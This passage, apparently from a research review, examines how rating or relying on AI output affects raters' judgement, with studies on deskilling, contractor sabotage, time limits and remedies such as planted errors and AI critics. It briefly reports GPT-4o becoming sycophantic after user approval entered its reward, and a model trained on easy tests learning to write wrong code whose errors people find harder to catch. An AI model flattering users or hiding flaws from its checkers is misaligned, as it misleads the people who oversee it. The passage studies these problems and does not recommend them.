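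Some experiments found no harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people used an AI assistant to find the root cause of a problem, then answered questions about the task without it. Those who had used AI did no worse, and less-educated participants did slightly better. However, the questions covered the case participants had just worked on, so they could draw on what the assistant had told them. The tests that found harm mostly asked people to solve new problems.

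*When AI performs, what remains?* also reports a study of 117 university students in which ChatGPT improved their essays but made no significant difference to what they learned. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that people's ability to work without AI tends to be unchanged or lower after they use its help, depending on how they interact with it. It also concludes that current evidence doesn't prove AI is reducing learning at scale.

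### When judging other people's work improves one's own

Rating might instead make people better at a task. Schools rely on this idea in peer assessment, where students mark each other's work, and in comparative judgement, where they repeatedly choose the better of two pieces. Comparative judgement is almost the same as giving preference labels.

Psychologists have studied a related idea, the worked-example effect, in which beginners learn more from studying a step-by-step solution than from solving the problem themselves. Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues tested both ideas on paid crowdworkers in *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2016). The workers had to answer questions that took several web searches and write down each step. About 370 to 400 people started in each of five groups, which differed in what they did before the test questions.

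| Training | Test answers correct | Share of people who reached the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 53% |
| Read two expert solutions | 61% | 52% |
| Checked two other workers' solutions | 55% | 44% |
| Solved two extra problems | 54% | 25% |
| Solved two problems, then saw expert solutions | 51% | 26% |

Workers who checked other people's solutions later did better than workers with no training, and about as well as workers who had practised. This gain is less certain than the gain from expert solutions, because more people dropped out and those who stayed may have been more committed. It was also statistically significant only in an analysis that treated all of one person's answers as independent. Dropout is unlikely to explain the gain from expert solutions, because about the same share of people reached the test with them as with no training.

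The checkers saw the answer, the steps behind it and the failed attempts, and had to answer a series of questions about the solution's quality rather than simply approve it. Whether the solution was right had no clear effect on how well they did later, but people who checked longer, more detailed solutions tended to do better. In a second experiment, workers who checked a short solution and then a long one did almost exactly as well as those who read expert solutions, though neither group did significantly better than workers who checked solutions picked without regard to length.

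The checkers may have learned mainly what the employer wanted. They rated the exercise 3.96 out of 5 for helping them understand the task and 3.08 for improving their general search skills. A contractor who rates answers for months could likewise become very good at applying one company's guidelines without becoming a better lawyer or programmer.

Doroudi and colleagues report that Zhu, Dow and colleagues (2014), in *Reviewing versus Doing*, found that reviewing other workers' output was better training than doing more tasks. Those tasks were creative, such as brainstorming, and had no single right answer. Merely seeing other people's work may not be enough. In *Not Everyone Writes Good Examples but Good Examples Can Come from Anywhere*, Doroudi, Kamar and Brunskill found that showing crowdworkers one or two randomly chosen product reviews by their peers didn't significantly improve the reviews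 they wrote afterwards.

Judging others' work can also change how hard people work. Horton and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Wielding Peer Effects in Online Production*, paid people to label objects in a photograph, judge another worker's labels and then label a second photograph. People who judged a worker who had written 11 labels went on to write more labels themselves than people who judged a worker who had written two. In a further experiment, the instructions asked for exactly two labels per photograph, but people who had judged an 11-label worker still wrote more than two. These experiments measured effort, not skill, but they support the claim that judging changes the judge's own standard.

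The learning studies and the chatbot experiments conflict less than they seem to. A worked example and a chatbot's reply can contain the same correct solution, but learners got different amounts of practice with it. Doroudi and colleagues kept people on an expert solution for at least 30 seconds to encourage them to read it, then gave them new problems. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, most people with a chatbot mainly wanted the answer and had no reason to read the steps.

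Under the expertise reversal effect, more advanced students learn more by solving problems than by reading solutions, although later work found that examples helped both beginners and advanced students in a subject with less clear-cut problems. A newcomer who rates good answers might therefore learn a lot from them. Experienced lawyers and programmers, whom AI companies increasingly hire as raters, might learn less from reading answers and lose more by not writing their own.

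### From accepting answers to rating them

People in the chatbot experiments used AI to avoid work they would otherwise have done. A rater who compares two legal memos wouldn't otherwise have written one, so the rating itself doesn't replace any practice. The effect on their skill depends on what other work the job replaces. A lawyer who rates answers for five hours a week and drafts contracts the rest of the time still gets plenty of practice, but one who gives up legal work to rate full-time may not, however carefully they judge.

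The form of the rating also matters. Project Lily reviewers have to justify each choice in writing, which resembles the work of the crowdworkers who checked solutions, while a user who presses thumbs-up is more like someone who takes an answer and moves on. The chatbot experiments apply most directly to contractors who secretly have a chatbot do their rating, because they avoid the work that would maintain their judgement.

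The experiments lasted between about ten minutes and an hour, but raters may work for months, so it is hard to say how large any effect on them would be. Multiplying a six-point loss by the number of working days would be wrong, because part of that loss may be a brief drop in effort or a missed lesson. A short experiment also can't rule out a slow decline like the one seen in some doctors' unaided performance after their clinics introduced AI.

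A direct test would randomly assign new contractors to write answers, to rate answers with written reasons, or to rate them with a single click. Researchers would test how well each group solves problems and finds errors before the work starts, after three months, and a month after it ends. Testing both abilities would show whether judgement declines along with problem-solving. Companies that screen applicants already have the first measurement, and could repeat the screening test later with different questions. To separate the effect of rating from other changes over those months, they would also have to retest applicants who passed but took other work.

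## Evidence from raters and reviewers at work

Most of the experiments on people who judge or use AI output lasted less than an hour, and the participants' jobs were not at stake. Raters and reviewers do this work for months, under time limits, pay rules and quality checks. Evidence from their workplaces better reflects real working conditions, but it is harder to interpret because nobody assigned these people at random and several things usually changed at once.

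### Contractors who stop judging

Companies that supply raters to OpenAI have removed some of them for having AI do the work, as Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026). He interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom said people had been removed for this. One contractor who admitted using AI said they had felt no joy in the work, and shared what they described as a termination letter over doubts about the work's "authenticity". Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

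These accounts show that the practice exists but not how common it is. Under internal rules, people who check other contractors' work should avoid AI detection tools, which the rules describe as unreliable, and judge the overall pattern, including signs such as repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work. A quick rater with a formulaic style could lose their place unfairly, and one who rewrites a chatbot's comments in their own words could escape notice. Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, in which many programmers used AI against instructions, suggest that the practice could be widespread.

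A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or picked the worst one, to sabotage the training. Cox doesn't say whether this person had worked for OpenAI. International Business Times printed a fuller quotation, in which the contractor doubted that this made much difference because hundreds of other people were rating too.

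That is probably right about one saboteur, but it depends on how many other raters have stopped judging and what they do instead. In the earlier pair of answers, 69% of raters prefer A and the reward model learns a score gap of 0.80. The table shows what happens if one label in ten comes from someone who isn't judging.

| Source of one label in ten | A wins | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary raters | 69% | 0.80 |
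| People choosing at random | 67% | 0.71 |
| People copying a chatbot that picks B 80% of the time | 64% | 0.58 |
| People who always pick the worse answer, B | 62% | 0.49 |

Raters who choose at random shrink the measured gaps between answers by roughly the same proportion, so the order of the answers doesn't change. Sabotage does more damage per label, but many raters would have to do it to have much effect. Copying is the more realistic danger, because thousands of contractors could take their verdicts from a few chatbots, and their labels would then all lean the same way. If the chatbot were an earlier version of the model being trained, the labels would partly teach the model its own preferences.

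Neither behaviour shows that rating changed the person's judgement. People hand tasks to a chatbot because the work is dull, and someone who deliberately picks the worst answer must still be able to recognise it. Contractors who use chatbots give up practice that might maintain their judgement, but nobody has tested their judgement before and after they did so.

### Time limits, training and unclear standards

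In 2025, the Alphabet Workers Union (part of the Communications Workers of America) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. They published the results in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is the estimated time for a task long enough to do it accurately? (69% had such limits) | More than half of those with limits: often not |
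| Are the standards for staying in good standing clear? | Completely clear 14%, somewhat unclear 50%, very unclear 36% |
| How effective was the training? | Highly 15%, moderately 49%, not effective 36% |
| How often do you get tasks you aren't adequately trained for? | Several times a day 20%, several times a week 26%, at least once a month 37%, never 13% |

According to the survey's summary, 87% of respondents "regularly" get tasks for which they lack training. That figure seems to include everyone who didn't answer "never", even people who get such tasks once a month. Of all respondents, 46% get them several times a week or more.

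The union piloted the questions with its members, then posted the survey on social media and circulated it through worker networks. People with complaints were probably more likely to answer, so the percentages may not hold for data workers in general. The respondents included search raters, writers and people who check online content for safety, as well as people who rate chatbots. Their median pay was $15 an hour, while some Project Lily assignments reportedly pay more than $50, so conditions on that project could be quite different.

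The interviews are more useful as evidence of the rules, which don't depend on how representative the sample was. A worker at the vendor Telus said the company allowed, and paid for, only five minutes to check a video that could last three hours. A former worker at Outlier had about five minutes to read an essay-length answer, grade it and write feedback. On some Outlier projects, a task expired when the time ran out and the worker earned nothing for it. According to Guardian reporting quoted by casilli.fr, one rater of Google's AI had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes.

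Employers sometimes press raters to shorten these times. A contractor on Google projects told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the manager in charge of rating had warned raters to reduce their times or lose their jobs, because the company had not yet secured the project.

Under these rules, raters earn less per hour when they check carefully. At the $14 an hour that one Telus rater earned, a five-minute task pays $1.17. A rater who spends ten minutes on it still earns $1.17, or $7 an hour. Quick approval is then a sensible response to the pay rules, and a developer can explain it without assuming that raters have formed a habit or lost skill.

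Changes in the instructions can also look like changes in raters. Google used to encourage its raters to pass specialised content to someone with more expertise, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. Labels on specialised answers could then have become less accurate, although the raters knew as much as before. A fact-checker in Florida described three or four revisions of the same instructions in quick succession. Anyone looking for rater drift in these records would need the date of every revision.

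### Rushed work and lasting change

If raters judge poorly only because of a time limit, they should judge better as soon as they have more time, but if giving feedback has made skimming a habit, they will keep skimming after the limit is removed. The survey asked workers about their conditions and didn't test their judgement, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

Earlier experiments are consistent with both rushed work and a lasting habit. The crowdworkers who missed most of the errors in confident answers typically spent less than three minutes on a pair, which resembles rushed work. But the people who rejected unfair offers in order to train an AI were still stricter two or three days later, when they were no longer training it. Months of skimming under a timer could leave a similar habit, except that raters would approve answers more easily.

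A vendor could measure how much its time limit affects raters' accuracy by giving a random half of them twice as long on tasks that contain known errors. If raters caught 40% of the errors in the usual time and 70% with double the time, the usual limit would be lowering the catch rate by 30 percentage points. The vendor could then compare new and long-serving raters who all had the longer time. If newcomers caught 80% and long-serving raters 60%, the work might have changed the long-serving raters, or people who check slowly might tend to leave or lose their jobs. In one survey, 31% of respondents said an employer had suspended them, often without explaining why.

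Several survey findings suggest limits on how much the work could change people. The median respondent had been with their current employer for a year, and only 21% had stayed longer than three years, though some had probably moved between vendors doing similar work. More than half had at least one other job, which may have kept their other skills in use.

Some interviewees described work that didn't use their expertise. One person with a PhD said the company had been looking for experts in particular areas of biology, but now gave them the same tasks as people without advanced degrees. Another rater had become skilled at checking a model's answers for accuracy and tone before the company switched her without warning to unrelated tasks that changed each day. If people like these lost their skills, the cause would be lack of practice, which could happen in any job that didn't use those skills.

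### Users' approval and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model more sycophantic. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, and it is the best-documented case of ordinary users' approval contributing to a change in a model. According to the company's later account, its standard evaluations looked good before the release, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

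The episode shows that users' approval and experts' judgement can conflict. It is unclear how much the ratings contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI didn't publish a comparison that removed only the ratings.

The episode is weak evidence that using the model changed the users, because the update lasted only a few days. Users also chose whether to press the buttons, and a flattering reply may make them more likely to do so.

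Approval of a chatbot's flattering replies could rise over a long period even if no user's taste changed. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, of whom 500 approve of 80% of its flattering replies and 500 approve of only 40%. The overall approval rate is 60%. If half of the second group stop using the chatbot, the rate among the remaining 750 users rises to 67%. To show a change in taste, OpenAI would have to follow the same users and compare their ratings of similar replies over time.

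Lawsuits allege that GPT-4o's sycophancy contributed to several suicides, according to Cox. As a consequence of the sycophancy episode, Project Lily's reviewers now mark ChatGPT down for flattery, so a reviewer who becomes harsher on flattery over several months may be following this policy. Cox also found that reviewers see a summary of the user's past conversations with ChatGPT. This may help them judge what the user wanted, which the InstructGPT labellers had to guess.

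### How often people approve an agent's requests

Many coding agents, which write and run code on a user's computer, ask permission before actions such as running a command or deleting a file. Their developers can therefore measure how often people agree and whether they agree more often as they gain experience. The approval rate might rise because people have stopped checking, but it might also rise because the agent has improved, users have learned which requests are harmless, or the most cautious users have left.

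The overall approval rate can be a poor measure of how carefully a user checks requests. Suppose a new user receives 100 requests, 10 of them harmful, and rejects 8 of the harmful ones and approves everything else. The approval rate is 92%. A year later, a better agent makes only 2 harmful requests in 100. If the user is as careful as before, they still reject 80% of harmful requests, and the approval rate is 98.4%. If they have stopped reading and approve everything, the rate is only slightly higher, at 100%, but they now approve all the harmful requests instead of 20% of them.

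A developer would therefore need to know which requests were harmful. The records should also include how often users interrupt an agent while it is working, because an experienced user might approve every request but watch the results closely and step in when the work goes wrong. That user has changed how they supervise and may not have become less careful.

### Auditors who see an AI's verdict

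A study of professional reviewers provides more direct evidence that seeing an AI's judgement can change a person's. Headway, a US network of mental health providers, employs licensed therapists to audit clinicians' notes from patients' first appointments. The auditors pass or fail each note on 13 criteria, such as whether it records any history of trauma. In August 2025, the company began showing them a verdict on each criterion from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with a short reason.

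*The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment of Outpatient Mental Health* (McLeod, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) compares ten auditors' verdicts on 9,711 notes from the four months before this change with their verdicts on 2,677 notes from the two months after it. The average pass rate rose by about 2%, but the changes for individual auditors ranged from a fall of 35% to a rise of 35%.

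The paper presents these as changes for each auditor, but the confidence interval for the average change, about 0.3% to 3.2%, is far too narrow for ten people who differed by that much. The reported changes are probably for each auditor on each criterion.

When auditors agreed with the AI on less than 90% of notes for a criterion, their pass rates hardly changed. When they agreed more often, their pass rates changed much more, and in both directions. One AI could move pass rates in both directions because an auditor who agrees with it on at least 90% of notes must have a pass rate within 10 percentage points of the AI's.

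Suppose the AI passes 70% of notes on a criterion, and two auditors come to agree with it 95% of the time. Their pass rates must now lie between 65% and 75%. If one used to pass 45% of notes and the other 95%, the first has become more lenient and the second stricter, each by at least 20 points, though their average pass rate has moved by at most 5 points.

Chance doesn't explain the largest changes, though other explanations remain possible. Each auditor reviewed about 270 notes on average after the AI arrived, so random variation would usually move a pass rate on one criterion by only about three points.

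| Explanation | How it fits the results |
|---|---|
| Auditors defer to the AI | Fits high agreement and shifts in both directions |
| The AI finds evidence that auditors missed | Fits the rise in passes for trauma history, which a note may mention in several places |
| Clinicians write better notes | Headway retrains clinicians whose notes fail, so auditors and AI might both pass more notes; doesn't easily explain falls |
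| Patients or instructions changed | Could explain either direction, on some criteria |

Auditors gave fewer passes on whether the treatment plan rested on evidence and more on trauma history, self-harm and harm to others. McLeod and colleagues had no independent correct answers for these notes, so they can't tell whether the new verdicts were better. They also warn that agreement between auditors and AI can make the AI look more accurate than it is. Anchoring had this effect in the experiment with GPT-4's suggested labels.

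The auditors don't appear to have approved the AI's verdicts at a glance, since their average time per note fell only from 8.8 minutes to 8.1. They could still have read the verdicts carefully and given them too much weight. They were also better prepared than many raters. They had at least three years of clinical practice and had matched expert verdicts on at least 90% of criteria in training, and Headway reviewed their performance every quarter.

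The study offers reasonable evidence that some auditors applied different standards once they could see the AI's verdicts. It doesn't show that their own standards had changed, because McLeod and colleagues didn't ask them to audit notes without the verdicts afterwards.

### Doctors who examine some patients without AI

The best-known evidence on how well professionals work without AI after it has entered their work comes from colonoscopy. In this examination, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can develop into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied examinations done without AI at four centres in Poland.

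In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). All 19 doctors were experienced, having each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*.

The centres were still using the AI during the second measurement, and as The Hospitalist explains, they randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it. The study therefore describes doctors who were switching between assisted and unassisted work, rather than doctors who had stopped using the AI.

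Random assignment determined which of the later examinations used AI, but the main result compares unassisted examinations from two periods, so it isn't a randomised test of deskilling. Because the study included no centres that never introduced AI, other changes between the periods could have contributed to the result.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists changes over time, different patients and the season as possible explanations for the drop in detection. The study by Budzyń and colleagues ran from September 2021 to March 2022, so the first period was mostly autumn and the second mostly winter. They still found lower detection after the introduction of AI when they adjusted for other factors (odds ratio 0.69), but they could adjust only for factors they had measured.

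The confidence interval for the six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. A calculation that treats every examination as independent gives the same interval, but with only 19 doctors, the true uncertainty could be larger if some changed much more than others. Each doctor contributed an average of about 42 examinations before and 34 after, and one doctor's rate could easily differ by 10 points between samples of that size. That is too few examinations per doctor to tell which doctors got worse.

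The fall might also reflect reduced effort rather than lost ability. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that continuous exposure to AI can make doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it, as quoted by Scientific American. A doctor used to waiting for a mark on the screen might search less thoroughly when no mark can appear. Such a habit of attention might fade much sooner than a loss of skill.

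### Doctors after the AI has gone

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Norway that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it and after they stopped using it. The researchers recorded how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. A polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

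| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but afterwards their odds of finding one were almost the same as before AI (odds ratio 1.03), once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors. In the unadjusted average, they seem to have kept over half of the gain. That average is misleading because three doctors with low detection rates did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the final phase, which gave the doctors with higher rates more weight.

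The experienced doctors' results also showed no detectable deskilling, but they don't rule it out. The lower end of the confidence interval corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, not much smaller than the fall in Poland. AI hadn't raised these doctors' detection rate, so they may have paid little attention to it and never come to rely on it much.

The Norwegian doctors all went through the phases in the same order, and there was no comparison group. By the final phase, the less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice than in the first. If practice improved their detection and AI weakened it, the two effects could have cancelled out. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem with a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without AI also did not fall.

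Both studies could be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that unaided performance may fall while doctors are regularly using AI for other patients, then recover after they stop. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they used AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors did their final examinations an average of about four months after their examinations with AI, which would have allowed time for such an effect to fade.

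This difference matters for raters who see an AI judge's verdict on some answers and mark the rest alone, because their situation resembles that of the Polish doctors. If the company tested them only several months after withdrawing the AI judge, it could miss a problem that had affected their labels throughout the project. To detect it, the company would have to check the answers that raters marked alone while still using the AI judge on others.

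## Trials of ways to protect raters' judgement

A company worried about its raters' judgement could warn them, change how they work, give them better tools or replace them. Researchers have tested versions of each, mostly in single sessions and often on people who don't rate answers for a living.

### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

The simplest remedy is a one-sentence warning on screen. In 2026, Vicente and Matute tested whether a warning beforehand would protect people in their tissue-sample task, in which a supposed AI was wrong every time about one type of sample. Those with the AI classified 60 samples with its advice and then 25 alone. The table shows how often people misclassified the type of sample that the AI got wrong. The figures for the 198 people are averages over two directions of AI error.

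| Participants | What they read about the AI beforehand | Errors with the AI | Errors after the AI had gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 students | 20% of its advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| | 80% of its advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 198 people online | AI systems can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 243 people online | AI systems can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
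| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | The same warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In all three experiments, warned people made roughly 40% to 60% fewer of these errors than unwarned people after the AI was removed, so a warning probably helps. But this difference was not statistically significant in the first and last experiments. For the last one, Vicente and Matute rely on a weaker argument, that unwarned people did significantly worse than people who never had the AI, while warned people did not.

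In the last experiment, the warning hardly affected how often people followed the AI's bad advice while the advice was available. In the first two, it made no detectable difference to how they classified ambiguous samples afterwards, so some people may have kept the AI's rule. The warning took almost no time, and the students did as well with it as without it on samples that the AI got right. However, Vicente and Matute cite research in which a warning about bias made people trust a fair model less.

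Warnings address the claim that quick approval makes raters perform worse without help, but these experiments were too short to show whether a warning read on a rater's first day would still work months later.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A stricter remedy makes people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. Each of 12 questions described a classroom situation, and the trainees chose a teaching plan and the reason for it. One group answered, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. Another group saw the recommendation first, and a control group had no AI. Half of the recommendations matched the experts' agreed answer, and half contained a plausible mistake.

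When the AI's recommendation was misleading, people who answered before seeing it were right 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw it before answering. They also copied the whole recommendation less often (26% compared with 47%). They did about as well as the group with no AI.

Answering first could also make people cling to their own mistakes when the AI is right. In those cases, people who answered first were right 65.2% of the time, compared with 66.2% for people who saw the recommendation first. This difference could be chance, but Yan's estimate after adjusting for people's starting ability corresponds to a larger loss, between four and five points. If answering first gains 16 points when the AI is wrong and loses between 1 and 4.5 points when it is right, it raises overall accuracy only if the AI's error rate is above a threshold of 6% to 22%, depending on the size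 of the loss.

Similar procedures have had mixed results. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), they reduce over-reliance in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But in a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three of them failed to reduce the AI's influence, especially on people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people often find the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. Raters paid per task would also lose money.

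This remedy targets quick approval, and it also helps keep an AI's standard from influencing the labels. If a company records the rater's first answer, it can use that independent human judgement to test the AI.

### Pay and accountability

Shaw and Nave found that money and immediate feedback together roughly doubled how often people rejected a chatbot's wrong answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the effect of money without feedback. They asked crowdworkers to check whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. Trained raters had already established the correct verdicts.

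Some crowdworkers could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. On the 280 sentences that an AI fact-checker was least sure about, accuracy was 67.3% without the bonus and 68.9% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The bonus seemed to slow people down. It may have helped on the sentences that the AI got wrong, where accuracy was 61.4% without it and 67.1% with it (p = 0.049). But even with the bonus, people who could see the AI's reasoning and verdicts still followed its mistakes.

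The target may have been too hard to reach to motivate anyone. Someone who is right 67% of the time has only about a 6% chance of getting at least 80% of 28 ratings right.

Accountability could strengthen or weaken raters' independent judgement. Vicente and Matute suggest that people may follow an AI against their own judgement because others would blame them if they contradicted it and were wrong. Extra work can also discourage raters from rejecting an answer, so a company that asks them to justify their marks should have them explain approvals as well as rejections.

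### Planting known errors

Airports check whether baggage screeners are paying attention with software that projects pictures of guns or explosives into X-ray images of real luggage, and tells screeners straight away when they have spotted one. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take remedial training. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that the method also makes threats less rare, which should make screeners less likely to miss them.

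A company could do the same with chatbot answers that contain known errors. These would resemble the control items used to detect drift, but would test whether a rater is checking at all. The company could plant some obvious errors, such as a reply to a different question, and some subtle ones. A rater who reads an answer will nearly always catch an obvious error, so a rater who catches 70% of the obvious errors is probably reading about 70% of the answers. If the same rater catches 35% of the subtle errors, they are finding about half of the subtle errors in the answers they read. Training might help them find more of the subtle errors, and a longer time limit might help them read more of the answers.

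The company would learn a team's catch rate sooner than any one rater's, because a rater whose true rate is 70% could easily score from 57% to 83% on 50 planted errors.

Planted errors discourage quick approval only if missing one has a consequence. Suppose a rater whose time is worth $14 an hour spends one minute on an answer that should take five, saving about 93 cents' worth of time. If one answer in 20 contains a planted error, each miss would have to cost the rater about $19 to cancel the benefit of skimming. Few people would accept such a fine, so retraining or removal from the project is a more realistic penalty.

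Planting errors could also keep a rater's standard steady. In the experiments with coloured dots, people who saw a constant mix of colours kept almost the same standard throughout. If a new model reduces the share of bad answers from 20% to 2%, a company could restore the old mix by adding about 23 planted errors for every 100 real answers, which would increase the rating work by almost a quarter.

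Planted errors address quick approval and may also limit changes in raters' standards. They can also protect the next model, because a developer can discard labels from periods when raters missed most of the planted errors. This is fairer than removing inconsistent raters, who may be less sure of their opinions.

It isn't clear how well planting targets would transfer from screening luggage to rating chatbot answers, since raters who learn to spot invented citations may still miss a bad argument. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes experiments on whether the benefit extends to targets unlike the planted ones and whether it depends on feedback.

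### AI critics

OpenAI used planted errors to train an AI that helps raters find mistakes. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. The researchers then used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques pointing out problems in an answer.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its critique wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and included fewer invented or trivial complaints than CriticGPT did.

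McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic raised a problem, second reviewers who saw its critique substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time, compared with 6% for second reviewers without critiques. This suggests that raters were approving many flawed answers. However, the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the critic had picked out the suspicious answers and its critiques may have swayed the reviewers.

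The researchers didn't train a model on labels made with a critic's help, so their study doesn't show that this help improves the next model. They warned that critics might replace some human biases with consistent new ones.

### When AI help makes raters more accurate

Jain and colleagues tested which kind of help works by showing separate groups of crowdworkers different parts of the AI fact-checker's output, always with warnings that the information could be misleading. The table shows accuracy on the 280 sentences that the AI was least sure about, where it was right about 60% of the time. The 45% in the last row is calculated from the other figures.

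| What the crowdworkers saw | Overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations from sources | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Showing people evidence without a verdict worked best, perhaps because they still had to decide for themselves. When they also saw the verdict, they followed it whether it was right or wrong. Showing them two opposing AI arguments avoided over-reliance but didn't improve accuracy, possibly because there was so much to read. Every kind of help made people slower.

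If the accuracy rates in the table also held for other sentences, showing raters the AI's verdict seems useful only when the AI is right about 74% to 76% of the time. Below that range, raters would do better with the evidence alone. Above it, the company would do better to use the AI's verdict without a rater.

Jain and colleagues let the AI decide the sentences it was confident about and sent the rest to people. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences. Using people's majority verdicts on the uncertain sentences raised accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when people had the evidence. Some of the gain with evidence probably came from practice, because those people could have taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, people without any help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%.

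By that round, evidence no longer made a detectable difference. Showing the AI's full output, including its confidence, reduced accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Help that suits beginners can therefore make more skilled raters less accurate, so a company would need to keep testing the help it gives.

Combining human and AI judgements may not work for every kind of rating. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried it on questions from nine sources, including science questions, long texts and tests of spotting deception. Combining people's judgements with GPT-5-mini's raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, partly because the model was often confident when it was wrong.

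On the questions where the model was least confident, people answered 28.4% correctly on their own and 38.3% when they saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The model alone scored 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the model had answered correctly, and the improvement on the others could be due to chance. Another method split each question into smaller parts and asked people about the parts the model was unsure of. It helped with some tasks but not at all with spotting deception.

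AI help can make up for skill that a rater lacks, which addresses the claim that people who are worse at solving problems also judge answers worse. But it could strengthen the other links in the chain if raters adopt the AI's standard or get less practice at checking facts.

### Replacing raters

Companies can avoid some of these problems by using raters less. A program that checks mathematical answers applies a fixed standard, so changes in a rater's standards don't carry over to the next model through it. Someone still has to decide what to check, though. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for any program that passed two easy tests, it learned to write wrong programs whose errors were harder for people to find.

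Rubrics reduce the number of human judgements to the few that go into writing the criteria, so each one matters more. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that a rubric edit can pass validation and still shift an AI judge's preferences on other material, and that the shift carries over to the model trained on those preferences.

AI judges also depend on people. The AI fact-checker in the DeepMind study learned from trained raters' written demonstrations and preference labels. The researchers then tested it against verdicts from a separate group of trained raters.

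AI judges can also have consistent biases, such as favouring longer answers or answers from models similar to themselves. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, correct for this with a small set of comparisons that both people and the AI judge have labelled. Simply adding the human labels to the AI's wouldn't generally remove the bias. Their method applies the following subtraction to the training loss, and also adjusts for differences between the answers in the two sets:

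$$\text{corrected} = \text{AI}_{\text{all}} - \left(\text{AI}_{\text{sample}} - \text{people}_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

Suppose an AI judge prefers the longer answer in 70% of 100,000 comparisons. In a sample of 1,000 that people also judge, the AI prefers the longer answer 68% of the time and people prefer it 55% of the time. The AI's bias is then about 13 points, and subtracting it from 70% gives a corrected rate of 57%. In tests on summaries, short dialogues and other tasks, Xia and colleagues came close to the results of training entirely on human labels.

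The correction treats the human labels as the truth. If the people who labelled the sample had got used to long answers and now preferred them 60% of the time, the corrected rate would rise to 62% for all 100,000 comparisons. Replacing most raters this way makes it cheaper to check the rest carefully, but a shift in their standard would affect the results as much as if they had labelled everything.

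### A trial lasting months

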